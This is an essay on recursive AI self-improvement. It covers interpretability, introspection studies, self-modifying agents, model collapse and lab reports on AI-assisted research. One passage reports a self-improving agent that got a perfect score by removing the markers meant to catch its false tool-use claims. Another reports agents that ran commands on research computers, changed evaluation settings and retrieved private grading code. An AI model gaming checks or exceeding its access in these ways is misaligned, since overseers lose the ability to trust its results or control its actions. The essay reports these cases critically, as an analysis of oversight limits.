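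The instructions for building a brain are similarly distinct from the brain they produce. Kurzweil, in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, puts the compressed information in the human genome at 30 to 100 million bytes and concludes that the brain's design is about a billion times simpler than the brain. The biologist PZ Myers objected, in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010), that the size of a seed doesn't limit the complexity of what grows from it. Counting the transistors in a computer chip likewise doesn't explain the software that runs on it.

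Myers is right that a short recipe may not show how the result works. But a recipe can still be useful to someone who doesn't understand the result, if they can vary the recipe and quickly see what happens. AI developers can change a training program and test a small network the same day. Changing a human genome raises ethical objections, and anyone who did it would have to wait years to learn how the change affected an adult's intelligence.

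### How much can researchers explain?

AI developers admit how little they know about the models they produce. *Reflections on Dario Amodei's Urgency of Interpretability* summarises the 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, in which Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, stresses that people don't properly understand how a model's inner workings produce its behaviour. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah says this is because people grow such models instead of building them.

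Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained network is doing. In circuit tracing, one of their main methods, they look for the parts of the network that contributed to a particular output and ignore the rest. The result is an attribution graph, whose nodes are features (patterns of activity that often correspond to something recognisable) and whose links show how much one feature influenced another. For instance, if a model names Austin as the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph might have a group of features for Texas between the question and the answer.

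*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that attribution graphs give satisfying insight for about 25% of the prompts analysed. Covering everything in a leading model might take billions or even trillions of features, and researchers don't agree on what counts as a feature. They also find it hard to check their explanations, because testing whether a feature does what they think often means turning it up to a strength that never occurs in normal use.

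Attribution graphs need interpreting too. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) note that even simplified graphs have thousands of nodes for short prompts. They grouped features by their responses to a small set of test prompts and labelled each group. To check the labels, they ran 44,596 experiments on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, swapping one entity for another inside the network. The labelled groups did better than both random groups and groups with the same overall influence on the output. This is good evidence that the labels mean something, but it covers four kinds of factual question in one small model.

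Newer work tries to make the process take less effort. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) introduces an efficient way to trace circuits through individual neurons. *ADAG* (2026) automates the next stage, interpreting the circuits, by having a language model propose and test explanations. If this works well, networks will help people understand networks, and might one day analyze their own circuits one at a time. But each explanation is still about a particular output, so a large collection of them may not reveal general principles.

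### Where understanding has helped

In 2019 Lillicrap and Kording judged that attempts to explain trained networks were far from useful for making them perform better. Simon and colleagues are more hopeful, though they still call the understanding of deep learning "primitive". They say that researchers found today's training methods largely by trial and error and that theory plays little part in everyday practice. Networks have meanwhile become far more capable, without the deep science of cognition that Allen and Greaves thought the software would have to wait for. This is strong evidence against the premise that a mind must be understood before it can be improved.

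Theory has nevertheless helped in some places, probably most through the discovery of scaling laws, which relate a network's final error to its size, the amount of data and the amount of computation used in training. Simon and colleagues compare them to Boyle's law for gases, which people discovered long before they could explain it. If the error is proportional to C⁻⁰·⁰⁵, where C is the amount of computation, each tenfold increase in C reduces the error by about 11%. A developer who measured errors of 4.00, 3.57 and 3.18 with 1, 10 and 100 units of computation could predict an error of about 2.52 with 10,000 units. Developers use these laws to decide how to divide computation between a larger network and more data. Nobody can yet reliably derive the exponent, 0.05 in this example, from the data and the architecture.

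Theory has also helped developers set the learning rate. In a standard network, the best learning rate falls as the network gets wider, so a rate that suits a small network may be too high for a large one. Theorists studied what happens as width approaches infinity and found how to rescale a network so that the best rate stays nearly constant. Developers can now find good settings on small networks, which are inexpensive to train, and use them on a large one.

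Both examples improved the recipe without anyone needing to know what a single weight meant. They also partly answer Chiang's doubt about knobs, since developers could turn up size, data and computation. Turning up these knobs is expensive, and a lower error in predicting text isn't the same as greater intelligence, although the two have tended to go together in language models.

Scaling laws are especially hard to reconcile with the chain claim because they describe successors that don't exist yet. A developer can forecast how well a network a hundred times larger will predict text by fitting a line to the errors of smaller networks. The developer learns almost nothing from this forecast about what the larger network will know or how it will think, but the forecast is still good enough to justify building the network.

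Szabo had a more practical objection to self-improvement, based on long experience with evolutionary algorithms, which breed programs by mutation and selection. These algorithms learn only as much about the world as their tests capture, and he thought most simulations were too crude to be much use. He was too pessimistic about learning from text, since he expected even Wikipedia to remain nearly meaningless to computers. But he also argued that a program can't evolve a better version of its own evolutionary method, because the only way to find out how well a new method will do is to run it. Scaling laws reduce the computation this takes, because developers can use short runs to predict the results of long ones. Long runs are still needed, because a change that helps small networks can be useless in large ones, and a developer who doesn't understand why it helped can't tell in advance whether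 it will keep helping.

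## What do AI systems that help to build their successors show?

In the examples so far, people improved networks that nobody understands by choosing the changes and running the tests themselves. An AI system that had to do this work alone might need to know more about itself. Zhang and colleagues defend this version of the chain claim's first premise. They argue that a system can keep improving itself without human help only if it can introspect, by which they mean simulate its own operations well enough to find and fix faults.

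### The introspection threshold

In experiments, a language model that criticises and revises its own answers usually stops improving them after a few rounds. Zhang and colleagues compare this with von Neumann's critical size, below which machines can build only simpler machines. They propose a similar threshold for self-improving AI, below which errors accumulate and progress stalls. An AI above the threshold can make a real gain with each round.

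They also describe a program that would be above the threshold. It works in three stages:

1. A simulator runs the program's own source code for at most *T* steps and records what happens.
2. An evaluator reads the record and gives a verdict, such as a score.
3. A modifier uses the verdict and the source code to write a new program, which runs next.

If we call these stages *f*_T, V and M, Kleene's theorem guarantees that there is a program ω that behaves exactly like M(V(*f*_T(ω))), the result of applying all three stages to ω's own code. For example, if ω sorts lists of numbers, it might simulate itself for 10,000 steps, find that it spends 9,000 of them comparing numbers that are already in order, and write a successor with a better sorting routine.

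Zhang and colleagues prove that a program of this kind can turn itself into any other program in a finite number of changes. It can even replace its modifier, the part that makes the changes. To do this, the program stores the new modifier as inactive data, transfers control to it, and then overwrites the old one. They also prove that if a finite, self-contained program can make any change to itself, it must contain a description of its entire working part and something that can read the description. With a suitable evaluator and modifier, the program is equivalent to a Gödel machine, which changes itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile.

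These theorems are about what a program can change, and they don't show that it will get better. One step in the proof uses an evaluator that accepts everything and a modifier that tries every possible string in order. Such a program would eventually produce a brilliant design but couldn't distinguish it from the others.

The second theorem's requirement that a system have a description of itself is also easier to meet than it sounds. A quine, which is a program that prints its own source code, meets it. For a trained network, a file of its weights and a copy of the code that runs it would seem to be enough, and a company could give its AI agents access to both. The theorem therefore falls far short of showing that a self-improving system must understand itself.

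Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is still a conjecture. They have no way to measure how close a system is to it, and they don't know whether crossing it would bring sudden or gradual change. Von Neumann's machines inspired the idea but aren't evidence for it, because copying a body is a different task from improving a mind.

Zhang and colleagues give three reasons why current language models fall short. The first is a lack of access. An agent built on a language model consists of the model and ordinary code that calls it. Existing agents can rewrite the code, but they don't change the model. A model can't read its own weights as it runs, and the full list of weights would be far too long for it to take in at once. The length seems less of a problem for an agent with a disk, which could work through the list a piece at a time.

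Another reason is limited depth. A standard language model produces each word or word fragment in a single pass through a fixed number of layers, so it can't repeat a calculation indefinitely within one pass. It can get further by writing out its reasoning, because later passes can build on the text from earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues reply that the model is then working on its own text, which is different from simulating what its weights do.

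Their last reason concerns models' statements about themselves. When a model outputs "I'm not sure about this," it may be detecting its own uncertainty or imitating people who wrote something similar. Researchers have begun to find ways to tell the two apart.

### What language models know about themselves

Introspection is hard to test mainly because nobody knows the right answer. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) avoids this problem by planting a known "thought" inside a model and asking whether the model notices it.

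Lindsey created an "all caps" thought by recording the model's internal activity as it read text in capital letters, then subtracting its activity on a control text. The resulting pattern roughly represented capital letters. Lindsey added this pattern to the model's activity during a conversation in which the model had been told that a researcher might inject thoughts. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025, reported an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting.

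Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did this about 20% of the time when Lindsey injected the pattern at the best layer and strength, and other models did so less often. The successes are hard to explain as guesses, because the model reported a thought at the start of its answer, before the injection had affected any text it could read back.

In another experiment, Lindsey wrote an out-of-place word, "bread", as the model's reply. When asked about it, the model normally said that the word was an accident. But if Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activity before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. It was apparently checking its earlier activity, which Lindsey had altered. Models also have some control over these patterns. When Lindsey asked one to think about aquariums while writing an unrelated sentence, the pattern for aquariums grew stronger. When Lindsey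 asked it not to think about them, the pattern was weaker but still above normal.

A 20% success rate is too low for a designer to rely on. The successful reports also contain little information, usually a single concept. Lindsey warns that the model may have made up everything else in its answer, such as how intense the thought felt. An engineer would want to know things like how a model does calculations, but Lindsey notes that models can be wrong about this. Being able to identify a concept it is thinking about does not bring a model much closer to knowing why it fails at a subject such as geometry.

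A follow-up, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), shows how much the results depend on scoring. An answer counts as a detection only if the model clearly reports noticing an injected thought. If the model denies noticing one but adds that it is having its usual thoughts about bread, it fails, even though it has named the right concept. The rule is strict because an injection can make a model more likely to say "bread" without the model being aware of the cause.

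The other experiments Zhang and colleagues review had mixed results. Binder and colleagues (2025) trained one model to predict its own behaviour and another to predict the first model's. The first model did better, which suggests that it had information about itself that the other lacked. But Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on their judgements about language and found no such advantage after accounting for how similar the models were. In a separate study, models could estimate their own temperature, a setting that controls how random their answers are, but they were just as good at estimating another model's.

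Models sometimes learn facts about themselves that nobody told them. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that models trained to make risky choices could accurately describe themselves as risk-takers. But this self-knowledge seems limited, since Li and colleagues (2025) found that models could monitor only a small part of their internal activity.

I doubt it matters much whether models have privileged access to themselves. An AI system that wanted to improve its design could study a copy of itself from the outside, with the same tools that people use, and its findings would be just as good. Zhang and colleagues would still say that the system needed an accurate simulation, but it could run this on a separate computer.

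### Systems that change their own code

Some systems already improve themselves with only a partial self-model. One of the best known is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues (2025) built from a language model and a small amount of code that let the model run commands and edit files. It is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but uses testing and a kind of natural selection instead of proof. The system improves the code around the language model but never changes the model's weights.

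It keeps an archive of every working version of itself. In each round it does the following:

1. It picks a version from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. That version examines a record of a programming task it failed, and suggests a change to its own code that might help.
3. It makes the change, which produces a new version.
4. The new version attempts a set of programming tasks. If it still works, it joins the archive with its score.

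After 80 rounds, the best version's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real faults in open-source software. In a separate run on Polyglot, which tests programming in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Most of the changes were practical. For example, later versions could view part of a file instead of all of it, and could generate several solutions to a problem and choose the best.

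The archive was important because the best version had ancestors that scored lower than their own parents, and a system that kept only the latest version would have been stuck with those setbacks. Zhang's team also tried a system in which the original version made all the changes, so later versions that were better at programming never worked on their successors. It made less progress than the main system. This is modest evidence of recursive self-improvement in the full sense, because the main system had become better at improving itself.

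The Darwin Gödel Machine could read all of its own code but could not inspect the model it used for reasoning. It could run a new version of itself and see how well that version performed, so it didn't need to simulate itself.

Other systems change other parts of themselves. Zhang and colleagues sort them into four layers.

| What the system changes | Examples | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Its prompts and working notes | Self-Refine, Reflexion | The model criticises its answer in writing and tries again |
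| Its memory and skills | SkillRL, AlphaApollo | It builds up a library of tools and methods to reuse |
| Its weights | GENOME | An evolutionary process varies and selects small sets of added weights |
| The code around the model | STOP, Gödel Agent, Darwin Gödel Machine | The model rewrites the program that calls it |

Newer systems mostly aim to improve how versions are selected. The Huxley Gödel Machine rates a version by how well its descendants are likely to do, since a version with a mediocre score may still be a good starting point. The Red Queen Gödel Machine (2026) lets the tests evolve along with the agents, but in stages, so that the agents have a stable target during each stage. Zhang and colleagues classify nearly all current systems as weak self-improvement, in which a system gets better at its tasks within a fixed framework and gains eventually diminish.

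AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, has had more practical effect. As Novikov and colleagues (2025) describe it, people supply a program, mark the parts that may change, and write an evaluator that scores each version. Gemini, Google's language model, proposes changes, the evaluator runs each new version, and a database stores the promising ones for Gemini to build on.

AlphaEvolve improved part of the software that trains Gemini. It found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into smaller pieces, which made that operation 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve also sped up another common operation in language models by up to 32.5%, and found a scheduling rule that recovers about 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity.

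These results create a feedback loop, because AlphaEvolve uses Gemini and a faster training run helps to produce the next Gemini. Novikov and colleagues describe the gains as moderate and say that each cycle takes months. Gemini needed no special knowledge of its own mind to speed up the multiplication, because the problem would have been the same if the software had been training someone else's model.

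More recent models are much better at this sort of task. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's models try to make AI training code run faster. The speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. Timing the code is an excellent way to measure success at this task, but few parts of research have such a good measure.

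### Training on their own output

The best-known danger of training without an outside judge is model collapse, in which each generation of a model learns from the output of the last and quality gradually declines. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this by training a small language model on Wikipedia text, then training each new generation on text written by the one before. When they prompted the ninth generation with a passage about medieval church towers, it produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

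Hector Zenil argued in January 2026 that closed self-training of this kind can't lead to a singularity. A later version with two co-authors, *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, gives the reasons.

Suppose that a model's output follows the distribution Q, and that we train a successor, R, to predict this output. The successor's average error is

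H(Q) + D(Q‖R).

H(Q) measures how unpredictable the first model's output is, and the successor can't change it. D(Q‖R) measures how much the successor differs from the first model. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical, so the best successor by this standard is an exact copy. If the first model assigns a 70% chance to rain tomorrow and the right figure is 50%, an ideal successor will also assign 70%, because nothing in the procedure corrects the error.

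Real training uses a limited sample, which makes the problem worse. Suppose we draw 100 marbles from a bag of red and blue ones, replacing each before drawing the next, then fill a new bag in the proportions we drew and repeat. We can measure the variety in a bag by the chance that two random draws differ in colour. Each round multiplies the expected variety by 1 − 1/N, where N is the number of marbles drawn. With N = 100, it falls to about 37% of its starting value after 100 rounds and to below 1% after 500. Eventually one colour disappears, and no later sample can bring it back. Rare words and unusual facts could disappear from a model's output in the same way.

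Outside data changes the outcome. If we ignore the effect of limited samples and a tenth of each generation's training data comes from the real world, the original error shrinks by a tenth each generation, and about 0.5% of it is left after 50 generations. The error still shrinks towards zero if the share of real data falls towards zero slowly enough. With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, 1% of the error remains after 99 generations, but with shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of it remains forever. Zenil and colleagues use this result to correct the stronger claim that a fixed minimum share of fresh data is necessary.

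Researchers disagree about how serious model collapse is in practice. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) in which even a very small amount of machine-made data stops larger training sets from helping. Zenil and colleagues think such findings conflict less than they appear to, because they describe different procedures. A model tends to deteriorate if its own output replaces its old data, but it may not if the output is added to that data.

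A proof checker or the rules of a game can also show that a model is wrong, so outside information doesn't have to be data. Zenil and colleagues therefore object to machines generating their own training material only when the loop is closed, meaning that the model also sets the standard for judging its successor. They regard the latest leading models, such as Claude Fable and GPT-6.2 Astra, as better candidates for self-improvement than pure next-word predictors, because the developers of these models combine statistical learning with methods that construct and test explicit programs or rules.

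### Self-knowledge or an outside test?

Zhang and colleagues think self-improvement stalls because a system's model of itself is too coarse. Zenil and colleagues think it stalls when nothing outside the system can show that it is wrong. The two explanations are compatible, but I think the second has better support.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is the most useful case because it more than doubled its score with a benchmark to guide it, despite having no model of its own weights. Systems seem to struggle without such guidance. Huang and colleagues (2024) found that language models couldn't reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and often made their answers worse by revising them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect self-model wouldn't prevent model collapse, because the problem is in the data.

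Self-knowledge could still make improvement much faster. Suppose one change in 50 is a real improvement and each takes an hour to test. A system that guesses blindly will find an improvement about once every 50 hours. If a rough model of itself lets it discard most bad ideas before testing them, so that one in five of the rest is an improvement, it will find one about every five hours. This would matter a great deal when tests are slow or expensive. A single run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and training a leading language model takes far longer and costs far more.

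Zhang and colleagues could reply that a system with an outside test isn't really improving itself, because people wrote the test. People did write the tests for the Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve. But Zenil and colleagues distinguish between a system that works without people and one that is cut off from the world. A robotic laboratory could run its own experiments without people, and the physical world would still determine the results. If autonomy only means working without people, an autonomous system can have any number of outside tests.

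A harder problem is that good tests are scarce. It is easy to time a program, but we have no comparable test for which of two research programmes will look wise in five years. An intelligence explosion would presumably need progress on questions like that, and the tests would have to improve along with the systems taking them. A system that helps to write its own tests is partly back in the closed loop. The Red Queen Gödel Machine is an early attempt to manage this. It fixes the test for a while and then revises it, but that leaves open what makes the revised test better.

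Systems can also learn to score well on a test without doing the task it is meant to measure. In one experiment, the Darwin Gödel Machine was supposed to stop its agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect false claims. It had enough access to its own code to disable the check, and more self-knowledge would only have made this easier.

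A more serious case occurred at OpenAI in July 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the company shut down a service it used for training after finding that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) quotes OpenAI's account that five agents ran commands on its research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. Developers can't use a test to guide a system's improvement if the system can change its own results.

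Zhang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their theorems. A program that can change any part of itself can also change any safety rule in its code, so they want both the rules and the people who enforce them to be outside its control.

### What the AI companies report

The most direct evidence comes from companies that use AI to develop AI. Their published figures cover how much of the work the models do and which parts people still do.

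#### Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated how much of the company's research and development its model Claude performs. The estimate used a scale from the research group Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the levels. At level 0, AI plays no part. At level 3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, AI finds the problem, works out a solution, tests it and puts it into use without human involvement.

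Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, but none of the work Anthropic measured had reached level 5. People were therefore still giving instructions and supervising the results.

The estimate is rough. Anthropic's models produced the ratings from internal messages and other records, so AI was judging work that AI had helped to do. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges this risk and the lack of a standard method. The share of work that Claude leads is also a poor measure of how much faster the work goes. Claude could lead a quarter of all tasks and save almost no time if those tasks were the easiest ones, or if checking the results took people as long as doing the work themselves.

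METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, directly studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models, with access to the company's internal data and staff for about 11 weeks. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised its researchers.

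METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that the use of AI accounted for about 80% of it. If the overall pace doubled, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. In informal polls, those who used the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought, and because faster individuals don't necessarily make a company faster by the same amount. If ten people write code 12 times as fast but all have to wait for the same computers to run their experiments, the experiments will take just as long.

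METR's evidence also has limits. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in general ability. METR also discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence its researchers had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors, so outsiders have to take some of the conclusions on trust. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

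Most of the gain came from models that assist researchers, and few contributions so far have been fully autonomous. Anthropic has also tested Claude on deciding what to try next, which still takes up much of researchers' time. At difficult points in real research sessions, Claude's judgement about the next step matched the human researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. As far as Anthropic's account shows, this improvement did not require giving Claude a better model of itself.

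#### OpenAI

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an automated research intern. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, the company defines this as a system that can complete well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

According to a second report in November, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks that researchers gave them in October and that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate varied greatly with the type of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

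The figures cover only tasks that researchers chose to hand over. Researchers probably kept back many tasks that they expected the agents to fail, so the agents might do worse on a random sample of all research tasks. Researchers may also have handed over harder work as the year went on, in which case the agents improved by more than the figures show.

In the September report, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. Agents do a growing share of the work between the first and final decisions, but according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI stressed that people still choose what to work on, decide which findings to follow up, and make the final decision on expanding, pausing or releasing a system.

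#### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but its internal index of model ability had kept rising at a steady rate. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to the work. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

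The amount of code that AI writes is an unreliable measure of progress. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May, according to State of AI, and Google's models also wrote most of Google's code. Yet Anthropic seems to have roughly doubled its pace, while Google reported no significant change. The companies use different indexes, so the difference may be smaller than it looks. Google may also have been slower to reorganise its research around the new tools.

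Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior figure at Google DeepMind, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), in The News International, reports his view that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, had been a major factor in the company's recent gains. The work may have sped up since the October report, or he may have been counting any useful help from AI, which can be large without changing the overall trend. Either way, he was describing a process in which people still steered most changes to the code.

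## Must a more intelligent successor be a larger single mind?

The third premise of the chain claim is that a more intelligent successor must be larger than its designer. This is easy to assume because AI companies usually build a more capable model by training a bigger network for longer, but that doesn't make greater size a requirement. The claim also assumes that each link in the chain is a single mind, although the companies that use AI to develop AI rely on teams of people and many copies of a model at once.

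### Two programs that play Go

The board game Go was an early test of the premise about size. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, four games to one. The following year Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0 (*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*).

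AlphaGo Zero started with random weights and the rules of Go. To choose each move, it used its network to guide a search through possible continuations. The search usually found a stronger move than the network would have alone. Training adjusted the network to imitate the search's choices and to predict the winner. The improved network then guided a better search, and the cycle repeated.

| | AlphaGo Lee | AlphaGo Zero (three-day version) |
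|---|---|---|
| Networks | Two, with 12 main layers each | One, with 39 main layers |
| Weights, estimated from the layer sizes | About 14 million | About 23 million |
| Input | The stones, plus features that people designed | The stones only |
| Human games in training | Yes | None |
| Search | Includes fast random games | No random games |
| Training time | Several months | Three days |
| Chips used in the match | 48 | 4 |

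AlphaGo Zero has the simpler design but the larger network. A later version had 79 main layers and about 46 million weights. After 40 days of training, it beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11. AlphaGo Master used the same type of network but was first trained on human games.

Silver and colleagues also tested some of the design changes separately. Replacing the 12-layer networks with deeper ones of a newer type added more than 600 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Merging the two networks into one, which roughly halves the number of weights, added about 600 more. The change that made the program larger and the one that made it smaller helped by similar amounts.

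AlphaGo Zero may well have a shorter description length than AlphaGo Lee. AlphaGo Lee's weights depend on a large collection of human games, which a full description would have to include. The training program, the rules of Go and a short random seed would be enough to regenerate AlphaGo Zero's weights, if every step of the run happened in a fixed order.

AlphaGo Zero used four chips in the match, but training it took far more computing. During the three days of training, it played 4.9 million games against itself, at about 0.4 seconds a move. If a game lasts 200 moves, that is more than 12 years of play, so well over a thousand games must have been running at once. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, credit better hardware as well as better algorithms for the fall in power use between versions.

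### How much size does an ability need?

Language models have a much wider range of abilities than Go programs. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) measures a model's density, which is its ability per weight relative to a reference series of models. A model with 10 billion weights that does as well as a reference model with 20 billion has a density of 2. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports that density on reasoning tests doubles about every 3.5 months. At that rate, a level of ability that needs 100 billion weights now will need only about 9 billion in a year.

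The number of weights needed to store facts does not shrink in this way. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* covers 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026. If the doubling applied to facts, accuracy at a fixed size should have risen by about 15 percentage points a year. It rose by about 1.6 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A tenfold increase in weights added about 15 points. A successor that has to remember more facts probably has to be larger. But a designer can look most facts up, so this is a weak reason to expect every machine in a series to be larger than the last.

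The computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of ability is also falling. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 did in 2020. It does much better on a broad test of knowledge, even though it has only about 21 billion weights, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

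Other estimates vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three that imply a threefold or fourfold fall each year. One, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), tracks the price of running models that anyone can download, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* puts the annual fall in training computation at about 60-fold. A commenter on LessWrong objected that this result depends heavily on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used a lot of computation to make up for inefficient methods.

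All these figures measure progress in reaching an old level of ability with fewer resources, but each successor in the chain must reach a new level. Suppose a better successor would need five times as many weights as its designer with today's methods, but new methods cut the requirement to a tenth. The successor would then be half the size of its designer. If today's methods would require 30 times as many weights, the successor would be three times the size of its designer.

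Developers have tended to use the computation saved by better algorithms for larger training runs. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which uses data up to 2023, found that better algorithms had contributed about half as much to improvements in language models as additional computation had. Some algorithms also work best at large scale. In a comparison described by Epoch AI, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was about 6 times as efficient as an older type of network in a small training run and 26 times as efficient in one 30 times larger.

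Small models may also depend on large ones for their ability. DistilBERT kept 97% of the ability of the larger, earlier model BERT, with 40% fewer weights and about 3% of the training computation. But it learned by imitating BERT, so someone had to train BERT first.

GPT-5 is an exception to the pattern. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less computation to train it than to train GPT-4.5, because the company concentrated on the later stages of training in a smaller model. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more again. Companies rarely publish the sizes of their leading models, so the best ones may still be the biggest. Even if they are, a larger network doesn't require a larger designer, since a programmer can double the number of layers by changing one number in the training program.

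### Other routes to a singularity

Vinge never restricted the idea of a singularity to a series of ever-larger machines. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise:

- People might build a computer that is awake and more intelligent than they are.
- A large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up" as a single intelligence.
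- People might become so closely linked to computers that the combination counts as superhuman.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

Only the first route looks much like the chain of ever-larger minds. In the second, nobody has to design the mind that emerges. Vinge thought that strengthening human intelligence with networks and better interfaces was probably much easier than building an AI from scratch, because people already have working minds to build on. He guessed that even in 1993, someone with a PhD and a good computer could get top marks on any written intelligence test.

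Vinge also discussed running the same mind faster, which he called "weak superhumanity". A mind running 1,000 times as fast as a person's could fit a 40-year career into about two weeks. But Vinge doubted that speed could replace a better design. He asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight, though he allowed that it might if the dog's mind were cleverly rewired first.

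AlphaGo Zero shows how much extra thinking can improve play without changing the network. Its Elo rating is 3,055 when it plays the first move its network suggests, and 5,185 when it searches for five seconds before each move. That gap means the version without search should win only about one game in 200,000. More search time can produce better moves because Go has exact rules and a definite winner. People also have ways to check their ideas and build on them, especially when they write things down, but dogs have no comparable method. A faster human-like mind might therefore get much further than a faster dog.

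### Dividing the work

Many copies of a mind could also achieve more than a single copy, without any of them being more intelligent. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that adding copies is less effective in research than in manufacturing. Twice as many identical factories can make twice as many cars, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing, because two copies of a blueprint are no more useful than one.

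The benefit of extra copies therefore depends on how well they can divide a problem and combine their results. Suppose a project would take one researcher 100 days, and 10 of those days are spent on steps that must happen one after another. If 90 copies share the rest perfectly, they will finish in 11 days, and even a million copies would need at least 10 days.

Some very large problems divide well into smaller ones. In October 2026, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the finite simple groups are the basic pieces of all finite groups. The theorem lists all of these pieces. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof in more than 500 articles, totaling roughly 15,000 pages.

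No single mathematician seems to have had the whole proof in mind. 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) reports that nobody had ever read all of it. According to Remmert and Waldecker's *Big mathematics*, the work had no overall strategy until the 1970s and involved duplicated effort and false starts. But experts understood the general plan, and Scientific American (2015) describes a 350-page book in which four mathematicians summarised it.

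Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which took 24 days to rewrite the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The result has 43.1 million lines. Reading it at one line a second, without a break, would take about 16 months. The team divided the job into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks, according to 虎嗅网. The pieces of the proof are mostly short. *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (机器之心, 2026) counts 2.05 million separate declarations, which average 21 lines each.

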